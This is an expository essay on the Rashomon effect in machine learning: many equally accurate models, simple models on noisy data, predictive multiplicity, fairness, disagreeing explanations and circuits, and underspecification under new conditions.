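Semenova and colleagues tested whether large Rashomon sets occur alongside good simple models in practice by running five methods, including logistic regression, CART and random forests, on 38 classification data sets. Nobody can measure the Rashomon ratio for such a mixed class of models, so they estimated it for trees of depth seven, sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any method achieved.

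On the data sets with the largest ratios, the five methods' training errors were within about five percentage points of one another, and each method's test error was within about five points of its training error. This supports the theory, but five points is a wide margin, about equal to the gap between the forest and the full logistic regression in the hepatitis data.

Even the "large" ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less. At 10⁻³⁷ per cent, an analyst drawing trees at random would need about 10³⁹ draws to expect one good tree, so random draws cannot explain why the simpler methods did well. Simple models must be much more common among the good models than chance would make them, which could be the case if the premise about nearby simple models holds.

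Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy test based on these results. An analyst runs several different methods, and if they perform similarly, it is probably worth searching for a simpler model. The test is less useful when logistic regression is one of the methods and performs about as well as the rest, because the analyst already has a fairly simple model and the test only helps in deciding whether to look for an even simpler one.

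The 2019 version, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, also reported experiments on 52 data sets, 38 for classification and 14 for regression. For a series of increasingly large classes, such as trees of depth one, two and three, it plotted each class's lowest training error on the horizontal axis and its Rashomon ratio on the vertical axis. The points form a shape like the Greek letter Γ. At first, larger classes reduce the error while the ratio stays high. After the elbow of the curve, the ratio falls steeply and the error hardly improves. Semenova and colleagues proposed the class at the elbow as a good choice, since a smaller class predicts worse and a larger one adds mostly bad models. The 2022 version's list of contributions leaves out the curve and includes a result about noise.

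### How to measure a share of models

A ratio of volumes depends on how one measures volume. Suppose that a model predicts how fast a pollutant disappears, that its half-life can be from 1 to 100 days, and that the good models have half-lives from 1 to 10 days. Measured by half-life, the good models make up 9 of the 99 days, or 9%. If the analyst instead describes each model by its decay rate, which is proportional to one divided by the half-life, the same models make up 91% of the class. Semenova and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst weight the models, but the default is equal weights, and weights that are equal across half-lives are not equal across decay rates.

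The ratio is also relative to the best model in the class, so a high ratio by itself is no evidence of accuracy. If every model in a class is wrong half the time, they all match the best one and the ratio is 100%. The experiments avoid this problem by using the lowest error that any method achieved as their benchmark.

For linear regression with squared error, Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio does not depend on the outcomes. With one variable of variance 1, a coefficient that differs from the best one by d adds d² to the loss, however well the best equation predicts. At a tolerance of 0.04, the good coefficients are those within 0.2 of the best. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the lowest loss, as in the COMPAS study, more noise widens the range of good coefficients. They lie within 0.1 of the best when the lowest loss is 0.1, and within 1 when it is 10.

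### Why noise might help

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why there are so many good models in fields like medicine, lending and criminal justice. Their explanation has four steps and depends partly on what analysts do when their data are noisy.

First, noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the outcomes are then flipped at random, it becomes wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Noise also narrows the gap between models' error rates. A rival that was wrong on 15% of cases becomes wrong on 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. At a tolerance of four points, the rival now counts as good, although neither model has changed.

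Second, a more variable loss makes training error a less reliable estimate of error on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two, and its main term grows with the standard deviation of the loss.

Third, analysts notice the problem in cross-validation and choose a smaller class. As Semenova and colleagues added more noise to real data sets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees.

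Fourth, the smaller class has a larger Rashomon ratio. They found this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The ratio falls as trees get deeper because the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. If a tree may repeat a question, ten yes-or-no variables allow 17,642 trees of depth two or less and about 3.1 billion of depth three or less. If 1,000 of the smaller trees are good, the larger class would need about 176 million good trees to keep the same ratio.

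The third step does the most to explain why simple models do well, and it depends on the amount of data as well as on noise. The main term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases reduce it to about a tenth. An analyst with that much data can use a larger class even if the outcomes are very noisy. The fourth step adds less than it seems to, since the ratio rises largely because the analyst has discarded most of the class.

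Another reason simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones on noisy data is that noise limits how well any model can predict. When that limit is low, a complex model has less room to improve on a simple one. If the outcomes were coin flips, for example, a rule that always gave the same prediction would be as accurate as the best neural network.

### How far the claim reaches

*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues, reports how large a tree has to be to match the accuracy of black-box models, which are too complicated to read. Trees with 5 to 10 leaves were enough on four recidivism data sets, and trees with 4 or 5 leaves were enough on four credit data sets. The COMPAS tree had five leaves, so it contains only four questions. These results are stronger evidence for Rudin's position than the ratios are, because readers can examine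 the simple models themselves.

The results of Ewald and colleagues support the same conclusion for COMPAS, but not for the breast cancer and car evaluation data, where small trees fell short. These exceptions are consistent with Rudin's view if the outcomes in those two datasets contain little noise. Low noise seems likely for breast cancer at least, since Breiman's forest misclassified only 2.9% of the cases in his breast cancer data.

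Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* similarly concentrates on noisy tabular data. But nobody can observe noise directly. A high error rate may mean that the outcome is random given the recorded facts, or that every method so far has missed a pattern. If analysts call a problem noisy whenever complex models fail to beat simple ones, the claim is true by definition. Noise also depends on which facts people record. A bank that starts to collect borrowers' daily transactions may find that defaults become more predictable, and that a five-leaf tree no longer predicts them as well as a more complex model.

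Rudin goes further and says that neural networks have not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Her theory shows only when simple models are likely to do well, which is not enough to establish that claim. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of data tables, are an obvious test. The fairest comparison would be with optimised trees and scorecards, not CART. It would report results on noisy data sets separately, because an average over all data sets could hide a difference between noisy problems and others.

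### Listing every good tree

A good simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. Ten yes-or-no variables already allow about 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, too many for a program to check one at a time. TreeFARMS, a program from Rudin's group, finds all the good sparse trees for a data set, which she says would have been practically impossible on a 1984 computer.

The program rules out large groups of trees together. It scores each tree by its share of errors plus a small penalty for each leaf. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and an error rate of 30%, for a score of 0.35. With a tolerance of 0.02, a good tree must score 0.37 or less. If the finished leaves of a half-built tree already misclassify 35% of all cases, and the tree will have at least three leaves, its final score will be at least 0.38, so the program can skip every tree that could be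 grown from it.

A user can search the resulting list for properties that the score ignores. A lender might keep only the trees in which more late payments never lower the predicted risk, a requirement called monotonicity. Hoadley's company built similar rules into its scorecards, partly for legal reasons. The lender could then look for trees with similar error rates for men and women, and ask loan officers whether those trees make sense. This filtering cannot raise the score by more than the tolerance, because every tree on the list is within it. If no tree remains, the lender knows that no good tree in the class meets all the requirements, and can try a larger class or a higher tolerance.

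The guarantee covers only the data that produced the list. If the lender compares thousands of trees and picks the one with the smallest difference between men and women, that difference is probably small partly by luck. So the lender should measure it again on new borrowers before relying on it.

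## What equal accuracy leaves open: individual predictions, explanations and new conditions

Two decision trees with the same error rate can make their errors on different people, so a lender who picks one from a list of equally accurate trees also decides which applicants get a loan.

### Predictions for individual people

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term "predictive multiplicity" to mean that about equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same case. Suppose two models are each wrong about 10 of 100 people. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 10, and disagree about 20 people if they have no errors in common. They can't disagree about more than 20, because at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. In general, if a benchmark model has error rate R, a model with an error rate of at most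 R + ε can disagree with it on at most 2R + ε of cases.

Less accurate models have more room to disagree. Breiman's two single-variable forests for the hepatitis data each had an error rate of 14.3%, so they could have disagreed about up to 44 of the 155 patients, though he did not report how often they did. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise makes good simple models more likely, but because noise also lowers accuracy, it leaves more room for models to disagree about individuals.

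Marx and colleagues measure the conflict in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the analyst replaced the benchmark with one other good model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one good model. Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. In the example of the machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, with 25 cases of each combination, a linear rule can get at most 75 of the 100 cases right. Four rules reach 75, and each is wrong about a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But whichever rule is the benchmark, every case gets a different prediction from at least one of the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

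Marx and colleagues computed both measures for linear models on the COMPAS data, which is used to predict reoffending. They found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which good model was chosen. These figures are worst cases because they come from searching for the good models that conflict most with the best one. Two good models picked at random would probably disagree less.

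### Choosing a fairer model

If good models differ in how they treat people, someone can choose among them. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) asked how much unfairness such a choice could remove. They treated a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a data set. Their benchmark assigns a yes to everyone whose probability of a good outcome is above 50%.

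Changing a decision adds little expected error when the outcome is uncertain. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, an approval is right 55% of the time and a refusal 45%, so switching from approval to refusal adds 0.1 expected errors. For an applicant with a 95% chance, it adds 0.9. With 1,000 applicants, a tolerance of half a percentage point allows five extra errors, enough to change the decision for 50 applicants with a 55% chance or five with a 95% chance.

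Dai and colleagues estimated these probabilities for three data sets and searched for the changes that would give two groups the same share of favourable predictions with the least loss of accuracy. In the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 people, closing the gap between men and women lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The loss was also less than half a point for people over 60 and younger people in a health data set, and slightly more than two points for men and women in the Adult data. Models drawn at random from the Rashomon set gave the groups much less equal shares, so a lender who chooses by accuracy alone would be unlikely to find the fairest models. Under United States law, a lender can be liable for a disparity if a less discriminatory model would have served the business as well.

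On German Credit, the equalising model changed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, while random models at the same tolerance changed them for 6.2% and 5.1%. Dai and colleagues see this difference as unequal exposure to arbitrary decisions. But their method changes decisions only in favour of the group with the lower approval rate, here women, and against the other group.

Their set also includes lists of decisions that no ordinary training method would produce. A lender needs a rule for the next applicant as well as decisions about past ones. The figures are best read as an upper limit on what a search could achieve.

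### Different explanations for the same prediction

Models can also agree on a prediction when an explanation method gives different reasons for it. *Rashomon in the Streets* measured this on 2,131 driving scenes. The models predicted a car's action from the positions and movements of the objects around it, and the researchers used them to identify the object that had caused the action. The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene as a network of related objects. They kept the 32 graph neural networks that performed within 5% of the best.

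They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each variable, to rank about 40 variables by importance for each model and scene. Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

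Thirty-two unrelated rankings would give an average W of about 0.03, so the networks agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The increase for correct predictions may be partly artificial, because counting only correct predictions leaves out some models, and W tends to be higher with fewer rankings. The boosted trees agreed much more on which few variables mattered most than on the full ranking, so the top of a tree model's list is safer to rely on than the whole list.

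A scene can contain two good reasons to brake, such as a person on the crossing and a ball in the road, and different models may use different ones. Or the networks may have so much spare capacity that they pick up accidental patterns. The researchers could not tell these causes apart with their data.

Apicella and colleagues trained networks that differed in one source of randomness at a time, such as starting weights, data order or dropout. They compared two networks' explanations only for cases where both gave the same prediction, using four explanation methods and measuring what share of the most important inputs the networks had in common. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of these inputs than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The difference was clear for spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms, but weak for two sets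 of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

They also counted the images on which at least two networks disagreed. On CIFAR-10, this was up to about half of the images, even though the networks were right about 86% of the time. Two networks that are each wrong on 14% of images can disagree on at most 28%. The total is higher because different pairs disagree about different images, as with the four valve rules.

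Apicella and colleagues caution that retraining reaches only part of the Rashomon set. Their results therefore have the same limit as those of Ewald and colleagues, because a good network that retraining did not produce might still disagree.

### True of the model or true of the world

An explanation can misdescribe its model, or it can correctly describe a model that misrepresents how the outcome arises. Disagreement between models is mainly relevant to the second problem.

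In the model reliance example with two identical variables, one linear model uses only X₁ and another uses only X₂. An explanation that names X₁ is correct for the first model, and one that names X₂ is correct for the second. The two explanations conflict only if someone reads each as a claim about what alone drives the outcome, since at most one of those claims can be true. So the disagreement in the driving scenes is a reason to doubt that any one ranking shows why drivers brake, but it is not by itself evidence that SHAP misdescribed the models.

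Finding out whether an explanation is true of its model requires testing it on that model. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using 16 good models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. When SHAP ranked different variables highest for two models, they changed each variable slightly and checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top variable than the other model did. The top variables differed in 10% of the comparisons on housing and 12% on wine, and the check failed in 76% and 66% of those cases, about as often as it would have with random explanations.

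SHAP did better on an easier test. In 94% of cases on the housing data, nudging the variable SHAP ranked highest moved the prediction more than nudging the one it ranked lowest. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method. But they used only 50 test cases per data set, and nudging one variable at a time can create unrealistic cases, as scrambling does.

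### Several mechanisms in one network

Other researchers try to explain a neural network by finding the part, called a circuit, that does a particular job. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives a unique answer. They trained a tiny network on the valve problem (known in logic as XOR) and checked its possible circuits one by one. They found 85 circuits that each solved the problem perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 535.8 ways.

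This multiplicity differs from Breiman's because the many explanations are of one trained network, without any retraining. It also bears on whether an explanation is true of its model, since all 85 circuits can be sufficient to do the job, but they cannot all be how the network does it.

The network was a toy, but similar results exist for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two sub-networks that both performed perfectly on the same language task and overlapped by only 4.1%. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons often shifted a model's preference from the right answer, Scar, to the intermediate one, Simba. Two groups of neurons with no neurons in common could each cause the shift for 3 of the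 10 questions where this worked in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. These are pilot results because the questions were so few.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that an explanation is unique. An engineer who wants to change the model's answer may need only one group of neurons that works. Having more than one explanation is a bigger concern for someone who wants to remove a behaviour completely, because a second group of neurons may also be able to produce it.

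### New conditions

D'Amour connects Breiman's effect to a problem he and his colleagues call underspecification. Training is underspecified when many models do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use, and neither the training nor the test determines which one the analyst gets. Breiman's 32 network minima were an early, small example. Cox had objected that test data come from the same source as training data. Underspecification makes his objection more specific, because some models that tie on the old data may fail on new data while others do not.

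The original study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), tested systems that are now old, so its measurements are mainly of historical interest. The researchers first confirmed that copies of a system trained from different random seeds had nearly the same test accuracy. They then gave the copies stress tests, which measure something that ordinary test accuracy leaves out, such as an image classifier's accuracy on pixelated pictures. The copies' results varied much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes ten times as much. With medical images, a copy's sensitivity to the type of camera depended on its random seed.

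The change of camera reduced accuracy more in some copies than in others, so it mattered which one a hospital had installed, and the hospital could not have chosen well from the test accuracies. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that in medical imaging, allowing for such differences between random seeds also raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

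Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied a stricter case, in which the models behave identically before conditions change. A simulated taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. They then compared the networks exactly using a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach. Eighty-two networks always completed the five jobs and took the same actions throughout, but the variables that most influenced those actions differed between networks. For example, fuel was the second most influential variable in some, while the taxi's horizontal position was second in others.

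The researchers took five of these policies and raised the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No amount of testing on five jobs could have distinguished policy 2 from policy 3. The vote did as well as the best policy up to seven jobs, then failed completely at eight, where policy 2 still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Policies with different variable rankings failed at different points, but the experiment does not establish that the differences in rankings caused the failures.

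Gross and colleagues also tried a looser combination that permits any action that at least one of the five policies would take. With the right choices among these actions, the taxi completed all its jobs every time, even when there were ten. But the model checker must find those choices before the taxi can use them, and that requires an accurate model of the new conditions. Limiting the taxi to the permitted actions reduces the search from 72,064 situations to 6,209.

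### Responses and their costs

The least intrusive response is to report how much the good models differ. A lender could publish the ambiguity next to the error rate, and Apicella and colleagues suggest that an averaged explanation should come with a measure of how much the models varied. The reported difference depends on the tolerance, and ambiguity counts a person as affected even if only one good model in a thousand disagrees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) instead uses self-consistency, which measures how stable a person's prediction is when the same procedure trains models on different samples of the same size.

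For large models, most of the work is training enough of them to compare. Feng, Zhang and colleagues reduce that work for one type of image model by producing several equally accurate versions in a single training run (*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*). Even a perfect report of how equally accurate models disagree still leaves the applicant with a refusal where another model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this as a problem of justification, since the lender cannot defend the refusal by citing the model's accuracy.

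Averaging the models, as Breiman suggested, gives each person a single answer. But it can hide the models' disagreement, because a 51-to-49 vote and a unanimous one lead to the same decision, and applicants can't tell which occurred unless the lender reports the count. Averaging also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions. D'Amour reports that when models vary widely on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best of them, as the taxi vote did at eight jobs. However, nobody knows which model is best on the stress test until someone runs it.

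A lender can also have the model abstain on disputed cases and leave them to a person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if the model abstains whenever any good model conflicts with it, the abstention rate equals the ambiguity. For the linear COMPAS models, 44% of people would get no prediction. Abstaining only when, say, a fifth of the models disagree would send fewer cases to human reviewers, but the lender must choose the threshold and how to weight the models. The reviewers may also be no more consistent than the models.

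The last option is to add requirements so that fewer models qualify. D'Amour prefers this, and recommends stress tests, constraints based on knowledge of the subject, and better data collection. It is the only option that adds new information about which models are wrong. A hospital that expects to change cameras can test its models on images from the new camera, and a doctor choosing between ascites and albumin as predictors can look for patients in whom the two do not go together. But the hospital has to know about the change in advance and pay for the new images. Requirements can also conflict, so that no good model meets them all, and a model that passes every stress test may still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.
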